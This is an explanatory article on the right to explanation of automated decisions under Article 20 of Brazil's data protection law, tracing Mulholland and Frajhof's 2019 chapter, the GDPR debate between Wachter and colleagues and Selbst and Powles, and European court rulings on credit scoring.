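# Caitlin Mulholland and Isabella Frajhof on the right to explanation of automated decisions in Brazil's data protection law

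## The chapter, its authors and the text of Article 20

*Inteligência Artificial e a Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais* is a 2019 book chapter by the Brazilian legal scholars Caitlin Mulholland and Isabella Frajhof. Its full title in English is "Artificial intelligence and the General Data Protection Law: brief notes on the right to explanation in the face of decision-making by machine learning". Article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law (Law 13,709 of 2018), covers decisions that a computer system makes about a person without meaningful human involvement, as when a bank's software refuses a loan or a recruiter's software discards an application. Mulholland and Frajhof ask what that person can demand, and in particular whether the law entitles them to an explanation when the system has learned from data how to decide.

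The chapter closes the first part of *Inteligência Artificial e Direito* (2019), a collection on ethics, regulation and liability that Mulholland edited with Ana Frazão of the University of Brasília. The chapter has five sections. After an introduction (p. 265), a short section covers the LGPD and the protection of the human person (p. 269), and the third covers the "right to explanation" and the use of data in autonomous decision-making (p. 271). The fourth (p. 276) discusses criticisms of recognising such a right in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on which the LGPD drew, and what those criticisms might imply for reading the Brazilian law. It fills ten pages, nearly half the chapter. The conclusion begins on p. 286.

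The second edition of Frazão and Mulholland's *Inteligência Artificial e Direito* is labeled "revised, updated and enlarged". The chapter has the same title and headings in both editions, and each part starts two pages later in the second, so any revisions barely changed its length. Readers with the second edition can find a passage cited from the first by adding two to the page number.

### The authors and the open record

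Mulholland is a civil law scholar at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio), where she coordinates Legalite, a research group on law and technology. She is also the sole author of a chapter in the same collection on civil liability for autonomous AI systems. Frajhof took her law degree and her master's at PUC-Rio, joined Legalite and wrote her doctorate under Mulholland's supervision. The resulting work, *Direito à explicação e proteção de dados pessoais nas decisões por algoritmos* (2022), develops the subject of the joint chapter at book length. It first examines the wording of the European and Brazilian laws, then a wider programme of impact reports, audits and documentation, and finally the kinds of explanation a person might receive. Frazão sat on the examining board, as did Miriam Wimmer of the ANPD, Brazil's national data protection authority.

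The chapter itself has no open copy. Public contents lists confirm its title, its place in the book and its headings; for the argument, the best open witness is the thesis, which cites the first edition by page. In the thesis's introduction and in its discussions of Article 20 and of audits, those page references run from 268 to 275, which puts all of them in the chapter's first three parts. They concern:

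- the part that algorithms play in regulating people's lives (p. 268);
- the importance of what is at stake in a decision (pp. 270–271);
- a doubt about the regulator's audit (pp. 271–272);
- the point that a review need not change the outcome (p. 272);
- the classification of Article 20 as a permissive rule (p. 275).

Much less information is available about the long fourth part. Frajhof's introduction has one reference to the joint chapter without a page number, attached to a summary of a European article. None of the passages just mentioned gives Mulholland and Frajhof's conclusions.

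Frajhof co-wrote the joint chapter, so her thesis is good evidence of what it says, but a citation at the end of a sentence covers little more than that sentence. The thesis's section on Article 20 also reuses, with small changes, passages from a chapter that Frajhof published alone in 2021. Where she does not cite the joint chapter, it is safest to assume that she is giving her own view, even though she credits many of the thesis's ideas to her exchanges with Mulholland.

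### What Article 20 provides

Article 20 belongs to the LGPD's chapter on the rights of the data subject, the person whose personal data someone else processes. It places duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides how and why to process the data. The article has an opening clause and two operative paragraphs in the official consolidated text, *Lei nº 13.709* (2018), published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress.

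The opening clause of Article 20 lets data subjects request the review of decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and affect their interests. These include decisions meant to define a person's personal, professional, consumer or credit profile, or aspects of their personality. The clause does not specify who must carry out the review, because the government removed the original requirement that a natural person do it, and paragraph 3 now reads only "vetoed".

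Under paragraph 1, the controller must supply clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures used for the automated decision whenever someone asks. Article 20 defines neither "criteria" nor "procedures". On an ordinary reading, the criteria of a credit decision would be the factors that counted for or against the applicant, and the procedures would be how the lender used those factors to reach a decision. Paragraph 1 does not require a lender to provide this information with a refusal unless asked, and it sets no deadline for responding. The neighbouring Article 19, on access to personal data, gives the controller up to fifteen days to produce a full statement of the data's origin, the criteria used and the purpose of the processing.

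The paragraph ends with a reservation, "observados os segredos comercial e industrial", which limits the controller's duty to inform the person by protecting the controller's commercial and industrial secrets. An unofficial English version, LGPD Brazil's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data*, makes this limit less clear by translating the phrase as "in compliance with commercial and industrial secrets".

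Under paragraph 2, if the controller withholds the information on grounds of secrecy, the ANPD may audit the automated processing to check for discriminatory aspects. The verb is "poderá" ("may"), so the audit is discretionary, which Frajhof criticises in her thesis. Its purpose is also narrower than that of paragraph 1, since the auditors look for discrimination, while the person asked how the lender reached its decision.

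Article 18 of the LGPD lets a data subject petition the ANPD against a controller and also take the complaint to consumer protection bodies. It also lets a person oppose processing based on a legal ground other than consent if that processing breaches the LGPD. In the thesis, Frajhof groups these powers with Article 20 as safeguards against unchecked automated judgment: review, information, a petition that can lead to an audit, and opposition.

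Article 20 does not contain the word "explanation". Scholars use "right to explanation" to describe what a person can obtain under the article, especially under paragraph 1. The phrase came to Brazil from a European dispute over whether the GDPR provides such a right. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, by Selbst and Powles, argued that it does, against other scholars who denied it. Mulholland and Frajhof put the phrase in quotation marks in both part headings where they use it.

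### Machine learning and two kinds of opacity

Paragraph 1 assumes that the controller knows its own criteria, which is reasonable for conventional software. Ferrari (2019) uses the computer scientist Pedro Domingos's definition of an algorithm as a sequence of instructions that tells a computer what to do. If a bank's programmer writes an instruction to refuse anyone with two missed payments in the past year, the criterion is in the code, and the bank can tell the customer what it is.

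In machine learning, the criterion comes from a learning procedure instead of a person. Developers collect past cases, the procedure searches them for patterns, and the resulting model applies those patterns to new cases. In supervised learning, a main form of machine learning, people first label the past cases, for example by whether each borrower repaid or defaulted. The model learns to reproduce the labels and then assigns them to people who were not in the data. It can therefore refuse a loan under a rule that nobody wrote and that perhaps nobody at the bank has ever put into words.

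A rule learned from data can be wrong in ways its makers would not have guessed. Frajhof retells a medical case that Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas took from Rich Caruana's work. A model trained on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who was likely to die rated patients with asthma as low risk, which specialists could see was a mistake. The records were accurate. Asthma patients did better because they monitored their breathing regularly and went to hospital sooner. The model had found a real correlation, but it had no information about the prompt care that produced it.

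Even when a model learns its criteria from data, people select that data, decide what the model should predict and define what counts as success. Frajhof takes an example from David Lehr and Paul Ohm: a bank trains its model only on customers to whom it once granted loans. The model is then less reliable for the kind of applicant the bank used to reject, because the data includes no examples of them. Another bank might deliberately accept a higher risk of default to bring credit to a poor district. A controller can describe these decisions, and therefore a good part of what paragraph 1 calls "procedures", even when it cannot state the learned criteria or explain why an applicant received a particular score.

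Opacity makes it hard to know how a system reached its result. In her thesis, Frajhof separates technical opacity from legal opacity. Technical opacity means the model is hard to interpret, even for people who can inspect all of it. Legal opacity means the law lets the owner keep the details secret. She also uses a finer division by the researcher Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes deliberate secrecy, the specialist knowledge needed to read code, and the complexity inherent in some machine learning. Frajhof adds a fourth obstacle that comes before these. People may not know that anyone is collecting their data or using it to make decisions about them, in which case they have no reason to make a request under Article 20.

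A small decision tree has almost no technical opacity. Suppose a lender's tree first tests whether the applicant earns more than 3,000 reais a month. If not, it tests for missed payments in the past year, and a missed payment leads to refusal. A learning procedure may have found both tests and the income threshold in the data, so this rule too may have no human author. But a clerk can trace the path, tell the applicant which test decided the outcome, and work out what would have led to a different one.

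A neural network scores the same application by arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer produces a final score. A modest network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and a single output has 20 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 12,100 weights, none of which stands for "missed payments" the way a branch of the tree does. Even if the lender printed out every weight, the applicant would not understand the decision any better.

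The two kinds of opacity can thus occur separately. A lender may keep a legible decision tree secret, and a research group may publish every detail of a neural network that hardly anyone can interpret. This is why Ferrari rejects access to source code as the solution, and why Frajhof warns that seeing code doesn't mean understanding it. A court or regulator can overcome secrecy by ordering disclosure, if necessary only to auditors bound by confidentiality, but such an order can't make a network simpler.

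Technical opacity comes in degrees. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, is much harder to follow than any one of its trees. Researchers have developed ways of making complex models more intelligible. One strategy that Frajhof describes is to build a second, simpler model using only the original model's inputs and outputs. LIME, a widely used method of this type, identifies which features mattered to a single decision. Most of these methods serve specialists, though, and an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to someone who was refused a loan. Developers can also choose an interpretable model from the start, but Frajhof notes that they sometimes don't, because such models can perform worse on complex problems.

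Article 20 mentions secrecy as an obstacle to explanation but not technical difficulty. Secrecy limits the controller's duty to provide information under paragraph 1 and allows for an audit under paragraph 2. Read literally, the article therefore requires a lender using an uninterpretable neural network to provide the same clear and adequate information as a lender using a decision tree. Frajhof cites the joint chapter on whether the ANPD could audit a controller that pleaded complexity instead of secrecy.

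## When Article 20 applies and what review gives a person

Mulholland and Frajhof classify Article 20 as a permissive rule and its European counterpart, Article 22 of the GDPR, as a prohibitive one (p. 275 of their joint chapter, as cited in Frajhof's thesis). A European lender that wants software alone to decide on loans must first fit within an exception, while a Brazilian lender can start using the software without one. Article 20 then gives applicants certain rights once the software has made a decision.

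### A prohibition with exceptions, a permission with rights

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. If the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records, the controller also needs either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

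Under the GDPR, a controller that relies on a contract or consent to make automated decisions must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. The GDPR's preamble also lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards.

Under the LGPD, a controller needs a legal ground for any processing of personal data, but no special ground for automating a decision. The person's rights to review and information arise after the decision is made. Almada and Maranhão (2023), in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, argue that the law permits automated decisions rather than merely failing to prohibit them, because a right to have such decisions reviewed presupposes that controllers may make them. They treat this permission as a right of the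 controller and argue that Brazil regulates automated decisions only after the fact.

The difference matters most for people who never complain. If no exception applies, a European lender's automated refusals are unlawful even when nobody objects, whereas Brazil's Article 20 helps only applicants who make a request. Some European scholars read Article 22 as a right that the person must invoke, which would make it similar to the Brazilian model. European regulators rejected that reading, as did the EU's Court of Justice in a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

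Even so, the two laws are often closer in practice than their labels imply. Loans and jobs involve contracts, and companies can ask for consent, so one of the European exceptions may apply. Companies in Europe may then also lawfully let a machine decide, and the applicant can only challenge the result. The European applicant's main advantage at that point is a guaranteed right to human intervention.

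### Which decisions count

The European threshold is fairly high. Frajhof takes her account of it from the Article 29 Working Party, the former advisory body of European data protection regulators. Losing a social benefit counts as a legal effect, and an automatic refusal of online credit counts as a similarly significant one. The Working Party considered ordinary targeted advertising low-impact, but not gambling advertisements aimed at people addicted to gambling.

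Article 20 requires only that the decision affect the person's "interests". Frajhof treats the article's list of profiles as a set of examples, so other decisions can qualify. Almada and Maranhão conclude that any legally recognised interest can support a request, at least until courts or regulators narrow the rule. If a shop's software denies a regular customer a discount, the decision would probably fall below the European threshold, but the customer could plausibly ask for a review in Brazil.

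Both laws apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, which raises the question of how much a person has to do before a decision stops counting as automated. The Working Party was concerned that companies would "fabricate" human involvement to escape the rule, so it required that the person involved have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider the relevant data. The LGPD has no definition. A 2019 Senate bill (no. 4,496) proposed one, but Frajhof finds it of little help because it lists activities that a controller might automate without specifying how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 20.

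Frajhof's own proposal is broader than the European guidance. She would extend Article 20 to systems that support a human decision, and ask in each case whether the decision-maker's part was meaningful. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other information plainly contradicts it. The word "unicamente" ("solely") in Article 20 is an obstacle to this proposal, since Frajhof herself takes it to mean exclusively. Her reading works well for an employee who approves whatever the screen shows, but is much harder to apply to an analyst who weighs a score against other evidence and sometimes overrules it.

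Almada and Maranhão's reading covers some of the same cases and stays closer to the text of the law. Article 20 expressly covers decisions intended to define a person's credit profile, so a credit score can itself be a decision open to review, even if a bank employee makes the final choice about the loan.

The Court of Justice reached a similar result in the SCHUFA case. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, which argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have less protection, because the scoring company would escape Article 22 and the bank would usually not know how the score was calculated. However, a European scoring company in this position needs an exception before it can operate, while a Brazilian one has to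 respond when someone requests a review.

### The test of what is at stake

Article 20's low threshold, that a decision affect a person's "interests", covers both a lost discount and a lost university place. The joint chapter distinguishes between such cases (pp. 270–271). According to Frajhof, one must ask which legal good the decision concerns and whether that good serves a social function that the Constitution guarantees. The chapter uses student credit as an example.

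Just before that reference, Frajhof also asks whether the controller is denying a fundamental right or failing to promote its enjoyment, a question she says she has defended before. Her premise is that data protection is a fundamental right that directly binds private companies as well as the state. A private bank therefore cannot answer that only the government has to respect fundamental rights.

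If a lender's software refuses a student a loan she needs for tuition, Article 20 applies because the decision is automated and affects her interests. Besides money, the legal good at stake is access to education, which the Brazilian Constitution protects as a social right. The next step is to examine why the software refused the loan. If the model gives low scores to applicants from certain schools because few of their former pupils appear in its data, the lender may be denying education to people who could have repaid. The same flaw might lead the software to refuse a shopper credit for a television, but the shopper would lose less.

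The test does not entitle the student to the loan, since a lender may have good reasons to refuse a student too. Its legal role is also somewhat unclear. Frajhof introduces the discussion by remarking that not every automated decision triggers Article 20, which might suggest that the test determines whether the article applies. The article's wording does not support that reading, because it only requires that the decision affect a person's interests. The test makes more sense as a guide to how closely a controller, a court or the ANPD should examine a decision that Article 20 already covers.

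### What a review can change

Mulholland and Frajhof also point out in their joint chapter that a right to request a review does not guarantee a different result (p. 272). Its purpose is to give the person a second examination of the decision.

Almada and Maranhão explain the value of that examination by comparing it with the right to correct personal data, which the LGPD grants separately. An applicant can have false data corrected, such as an income that a lender recorded as 2,000 reais instead of 5,000. But a decision to discard a job application is an action, which people judge by whether it is lawful and suitable rather than whether it is true. A recruiter may hold accurate data and still reject everyone with a gap in employment, including people who were caring for a sick parent. Correcting the data wouldn't help those applicants, but a reviewer can consider whether the rule was appropriate.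 Almada and Maranhão stress that review covers every stage of the process as well as the outcome, even though the reviewer may reach the same conclusion.

An automated review could hardly do this by repeating the original calculation, because the same model with the same data will give the same answer unless the model involves chance. The reviewing system would need corrected data, a different model or some way to consider the applicant's objection, so it matters whether the reviewer is a person.

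### The lost requirement of human review

When Congress passed the LGPD in 2018, the law required a natural person to carry out the review. The government removed that requirement in December through Provisional Measure 869/2018, a type of decree that takes effect at once but becomes permanent law only if Congress converts it. Almada and Maranhão report that when Congress converted the measure in 2019, it restored human review in a new paragraph 3, on terms that the ANPD was to set, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph. They add that both houses then voted in favour of restoring it, but the vote fell short of the absolute majority needed to override a veto.

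According to the veto message, which Frajhof reproduces, human review of "any and all" automated decisions would make the business models of many companies, especially startups, unworkable. It would also interfere with credit-risk analysis and reduce the supply of credit to consumers, which would affect inflation and monetary policy.

Lopes, Laurentiis and colleagues (2025), in *Right to Explanation*, reply that the government confused the interests of companies with the public interest and offered no evidence of harm. They add that Europe guarantees human review without any sign of the predicted damage. The complaint about evidence is fair, but the comparison with Europe is less convincing because European companies owe human intervention only for decisions above a high threshold. Brazil's threshold is low, so the same duty could produce far more requests there, and Almada and Maranhão expect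 that European procedures for human control would be hard to apply at that volume. But the vetoed paragraph left the terms to the ANPD, which might have been able to limit the burden. In its veto message, the government treated the duty as if it had no such flexibility.

Sardinha (2022) writes in *Direito à informação e à revisão de decisões informatizadas* that unfair and discriminatory decisions may persist without a human reviewer, but that compulsory human review may discourage digital business to some extent.

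Frajhof objects to the veto partly because she doubts that companies can build systems able to assess requests for review. She also worries that people without technical knowledge will not know how to deal with such a system or interpret its replies. Her other objection is ethical. She thinks the veto breaches the principle of human supervision, which recurs in guidelines from governments, companies and international bodies. In support, she quotes a second chapter she wrote with Mulholland, *Entre as leis da robótica e a ética* (2021), where they state that all AI must centre on human beings and operate under their supervision (p. 73). That principle concerns AI in general and does not show how the 2019 chapter dealt with the veto.

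Her main example comes from content moderation. In October 2020 Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer because it showed female nipples, although the platform's rules allowed such images for health purposes. The company restored the post only after its Oversight Board, an external body that reviews moderation decisions, selected the case. In January 2021 the Board recommended that users be able to appeal to a human when software removes content under the nudity rules. The software had correctly detected nudity but missed the reason for it, the kind of mistake a person would probably notice at once.

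Lopes and colleagues go further and argue that the veto failed. They reason that decisions about credit or visas involve ethical judgment, so Article 20 must still presuppose that a human makes the decision and conducts the review. This is hard to accept because software does reject applicants without anyone's involvement, even if it handles ethical questions poorly, and Congress tried and failed to restore the requirement they find in the text. Almada and Maranhão conclude, more plausibly, that the legislature ended up rejecting a right to human review.

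Controllers may still use human reviewers, and Frajhof recommends choosing people who know the field in question. Chatbots could sort incoming requests and pass on the complicated ones. But having a human reviewer doesn't guarantee a real review. The automation bias that leads employees to accept a score can also lead reviewers to confirm it, and reviewers may have to justify their decision at length only if they disagree with the system. A law requiring human reviewers might achieve very little if it didn't address their authority or how much time they have.

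Wimmer and Doneda (2021), in *"Falhas de IA" e a Intervenção Humana em Decisões Automatizadas*, propose deciding where a person is most needed by looking at the risks and nature of the decision. The risks include discrimination and effects that cannot be reversed. Some decisions also depend on values or context that machines cannot grasp, and for these human involvement can be an ethical requirement however low the error rate. Lighter involvement may be enough if a system is transparent, explainable and unlikely to affect fundamental rights. A review is of little use once the harm is irreversible. The student refused a loan may miss the enrolment deadline before anyone looks at the request for review, which is a reason to involve a person before the refusal goes out. This selective approach answers much of the veto's cost argument, and it fits with the joint chapter's question about what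 is at stake.

### Pending changes in Europe and Brazil

Both the Brazilian and the European rules compared in 2019 may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, describes its aim as cutting businesses' compliance costs. The opening of Article 22 currently grants a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposal would replace it with wording that allows such decisions only under the three existing exceptions. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The new wording would look more like a permission, but Europe, unlike Brazil, would still require a specific justification in advance.

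That text is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The package was still a proposal in mid-November. Turki (2026) reported in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the package would weaken workers' data protection rights.

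Brazil's proposed general law on AI, Bill 2338/2023, passed the Senate in December 2024. The Senate's version would give people affected by high-risk AI systems an express right to an explanation, and rights to contest decisions and to human review, taking into account the context, the risk and the state of the technology. This would restore much of what the veto removed, but a loan applicant would benefit only if the law classed the lender's system as high-risk.

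The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the Chamber and the Senate could agree on a text, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. In late August Aguinaldo Ribeiro was still the rapporteur, the deputy responsible for preparing the Chamber's version, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on consumers' rights regarding AI, which also includes human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

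## What an explanation must contain

Someone who wants a refused loan reviewed has to know what to object to. Paragraph 1 of Article 20 requires the lender to give them clear and adequate information about its criteria and procedures. The lender might try to meet that duty with a general leaflet on credit scoring, or it might explain why it refused this particular applicant. European scholars debated much the same choice in 2017, and the fourth part of the joint chapter covers their debate. Frajhof cites pp. 279–280 of the chapter for the two types of explanation in dispute, so she and Mulholland set out the distinction there. No openly available source shows which side they took.

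### Two explanations of one refusal

The distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). An explanation of "system functionality" covers a system's general logic, purpose and expected consequences. An explanation of a "specific decision" covers the reasons and circumstances of one outcome, such as the weight that each feature carried. A controller can explain only the system before a decision, but can explain both afterwards.

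Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 500 points. It adds 40 points for each 1,000 reais of monthly income and 10 for each year in the current job, and subtracts 80 for each payment missed in the past year. It refuses anyone who scores below 600. Before anyone applies, the lender can describe the three factors, the purpose of the score and the consequence of a low one. A woman then applies who earns 4,000 reais a month, has been in her job for three years and has missed two payments in the past year. She scores 500 + 160 + 30 − 160 = 530. The lender needs this result before it can tell her that she fell 70 points short, that the missed payments took 160 points off her score, and that with one missed payment instead of two she would have scored 610 and received the loan.

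An exception arises when the lender publishes the whole formula, because she can then calculate the result herself before applying. Wachter and colleagues accept this exception for simple or linear models that the controller fully discloses.

### The case for a right to be informed

Wachter and colleagues looked in three places in the GDPR for a right to reasons for individual decisions and did not find one. The safeguards in Article 22 do not include an explanation of the decision, which appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. The drafting history also supports their conclusion. The European Parliament wanted the explanation in the binding article, the Council of the EU proposed putting it in the preamble, and the final text followed the Council.

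Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to notify people about automated decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Controllers must give this notice around the time they obtain the data, normally before they have made any decision, so Wachter and colleagues conclude that the notice can only describe the system.

Article 15, on access to personal data, was harder for Wachter and colleagues because, although it repeats the words of Articles 13 and 14, a person can invoke it at any time, including after a refusal. They relied on the phrase "envisaged consequences", which refers to the future, and on national practice under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. German law had one right to learn the logical structure of the processing and another to hear the main reasons for an unfavourable decision, and the second would have been unnecessary if the first had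 covered those reasons. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice also let the credit agency SCHUFA keep its formula secret, including the weights and comparison groups. Wachter and colleagues concluded that Article 15 gives a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works, though they allowed that later court rulings might require more.

This is the weakest part of their argument, and they concede that the wording of Article 15 doesn't settle the matter. The German court found that a human made the final decision in the 2014 case, so it never ruled on how much a company must reveal about a solely automated decision. Austria's data protection commission once took the view that access could include the criteria and their weights, subject to trade secrets.

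### The case for a right to explanation

Selbst and Powles replied that Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. They argued that Article 22 supports this right, because its safeguards show what the information is for, but does not create it. In her summary, Frajhof gives Article 22 a larger role, as a foundation of the right.

For Selbst and Powles, information is "meaningful" if it means something to the person concerned, who presumably has no technical training. They judge it by what it lets her do, which must at least include exercising her rights under the GDPR and human rights law, for instance by working out whether she has a claim for discrimination. A bare list of the lender's three factors might prompt the applicant to check whether the lender has her income right, but she couldn't tell from it whether a correction would affect the decision.

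Mulholland and Frajhof prefer this practical test to one based on personal autonomy, partly because a vague appeal to autonomy would be a weak argument against a company's concrete interest in its trade secrets. They also do not prescribe a form for explanations. A rule that every explanation must list the principal factors might keep companies from using neural networks, even when a company could usefully explain the result in another way.

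Their more technical objection is that the two types of explanation overlap. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input and has no special rule for each person, so anyone who fully understands the lender's formula can work out the 530 from the applicant's data. Selbst and Powles therefore argue that a controller that can explain its system should also be able to explain the decision.

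Frajhof thinks this is not entirely true of machine learning. Models can change as they take in new data, and even when a model always returns the same answer, people may be unable to tell what led to it. A lender could run the same application through a neural network a thousand times, get a refusal each time, and still be unable to tell the applicant why.

She is right that predictable and intelligible differ, but Selbst and Powles made a conditional claim that set aside models that change. They also acknowledge in a footnote that developers often cannot explain existing systems at either level. Her point is still a useful warning, since a legal duty to explain does not make an explanation available. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* likewise criticizes legal debates for overlooking the technical difficulty. Selbst and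 Powles left feasibility out on purpose, writing that if a technology cannot provide what the law requires, nobody can use that technology without changing or breaking the law.

### The Court of Justice's answer

The Court of Justice ruled on this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved, and the agency objected that this would expose a trade secret. A federal court found that the agency had breached Article 15. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce that ruling because it considered that the agency had already supplied enough information,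 and the customer sued again. The Vienna court hearing that case asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose.

The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result.

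The agency could not withhold the information just by claiming secrecy. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision generally excluded access when it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court found this provision incompatible with the GDPR because it fixed the result of the weighing in advance.

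The ruling supports Selbst and Powles on the main issue. The Court found that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. Like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned from what a person needs to contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues were right that controllers need not hand over the algorithm. Their point about timing also still holds for notices given in advance, because controllers cannot explain a decision they have not yet made.

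An explanation of how different data would have changed the decision can be true but selective. The refused applicant needed 70 more points, which she would have got with one fewer missed payment, an income of 5,750 reais, or seven more years in her job. A lender that mentions only the missed payments has told her something useful, but if its formula also penalised her neighbourhood, she might never find out.

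### Paragraph 1 of Article 20

Several of Wachter and colleagues' arguments don't apply to the Brazilian text. The LGPD has no recitals, so nobody can argue that Congress moved the explanation into a non-binding preamble. Paragraph 1 doesn't mention "envisaged consequences", and the controller must provide the information whenever someone requests it. The paragraph also refers to the criteria and procedures *used for* the automated decision. That wording fits a refusal that has already happened at least as well as it fits a system in general.

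Frajhof reports a more cautious reading by Souza and colleagues (2021), who note that "criteria and procedures" may refer to how the algorithm operates. They add that the controller need not reveal technical details as long as the person learns enough to exercise other rights, such as review. In their view, the LGPD does not specify whether a person may ask for an explanation before or after the decision.

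In her thesis, Frajhof argues against adopting Wachter and colleagues' distinction in Brazilian law. She follows Selbst and Powles in treating the two types of explanation as complementary, and she would not decide in advance that the right requires one or the other. On this view, the refused applicant could learn both how the lender scores people and how it arrived at her score of 530. This seems the better reading of paragraph 1, since with only one explanation she would have to guess the rest. But if the law leaves the form of the explanation open, the lender gets to choose first, and it has some reason to choose whatever reveals least. Selbst and Powles's minimum is therefore worth adopting along with their flexibility.

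### Substance and procedure

In the last chapter of her thesis, Frajhof draws on the American legal scholar Margot Kaminski to divide the right to explanation into substance and procedure. The substance is the reasons for the decision, and the procedure is whatever allows a person to obtain those reasons and act on them. Frajhof calls this procedure a kind of algorithmic due process.

Frajhof argues that people need both the data that the system used and an account of how it ranked and weighed them. She quotes the Brazilian consumer institute IDEC, which says that people are entitled to know more than a score of, say, 640 out of 1,000, including which factors weighed most and which databases the score drew on. The right type of explanation depends on who is asking and why. Her examples include statistics, comparisons with other cases, and accounts of what would have changed the result.

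When nobody can extract reasons from a model, Frajhof relies on the documents that developers produced before putting it into use. These can be valuable, but they mostly describe the system. In the hardest cases, this leaves only one of her two complementary explanations, the one about the system, which Wachter and colleagues were prepared to grant.

In partial defence, she draws on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's *The Enigma of Reason* to observe that people also justify their actions after the fact, often without access to their real motives, and that others still accept and test the reasons they give. Perhaps we should treat the reasons offered for an algorithm's decision the same way, provided outsiders can examine them. But if a lender offers a plausible story that doesn't match the calculation, the applicant will contest the wrong thing. In Europe, the words "actually applied" in the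 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling should exclude such a story.

Procedure is where the Brazilian statute is thinner. Unlike the GDPR, the LGPD does not expressly give people the right to state their view or contest an automated decision. Frajhof assembles equivalents from other provisions:

- The principles of purpose, transparency and good faith support a duty to tell people in advance that software alone will decide.
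- The rights of access in Articles 18 and 19 let them see their data.
- A request for review serves as a way of contesting the decision.

She also expects controllers to prepare to receive requests, and thinks that failing to do so may itself breach the right. If the lender refuses to answer, the applicant can sue, and a judge may shift the burden of proof onto the lender.

Advance notice is probably the most important of these safeguards, because without it people may not know to make a request. It also has the least support in the article's text. A lender could reply that Congress created a duty to answer requests and would have added a duty to notify if it had wanted one.

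### Whether the LGPD grants the right at all

Frajhof states that Article 20 expressly provides for a right to explanation. Other Brazilian scholars disagree about whether "expressly" is correct.

Monteiro (2018), in *Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*, argues that the right exists and reaches further than its European counterpart. He begins with a bank customer who has no debts and a sufficient salary and wants to finance a first apartment. The bank's system calculates an interest rate far above the advertised one, and the manager can only say that the computer sets it. Monteiro derives the right from the LGPD's principle of transparency, which guarantees clear, precise and easily accessible information about the processing of personal data. He understands the right as entitling people to enough intelligible information to follow the logic and criteria behind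 that processing. He writes that Brazilian law offered such protection only for automated credit decisions until the LGPD made it general.

Monteiro's claim that Brazil went further than Europe concerns the scope of the right. It fits Article 20's low threshold, but it does not show that a Brazilian borrower will receive a fuller explanation than an Austrian one. Writing in December 2018, he still described review as something a human does. He later returned to the obstacles to the right in his doctoral thesis at the University of São Paulo, *Desafios para a efetivação do direito à explicação* (2021).

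Franzolin, Monteiro and De Laurentis (2025) argue the opposing case in *A (In) Existência de Um Direito à Explicação de Decisões Automatizadas* (this is Giovanna Voorn Monteiro, a different author). They conclude that the LGPD does not expressly grant data subjects a right to explanation, and that any right to an explanation after the decision remains restricted. They contrast this with the regulation of AI, which makes explanation an individual right. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Brazil's pending Bill 2338/2023 also uses the word "explanation".

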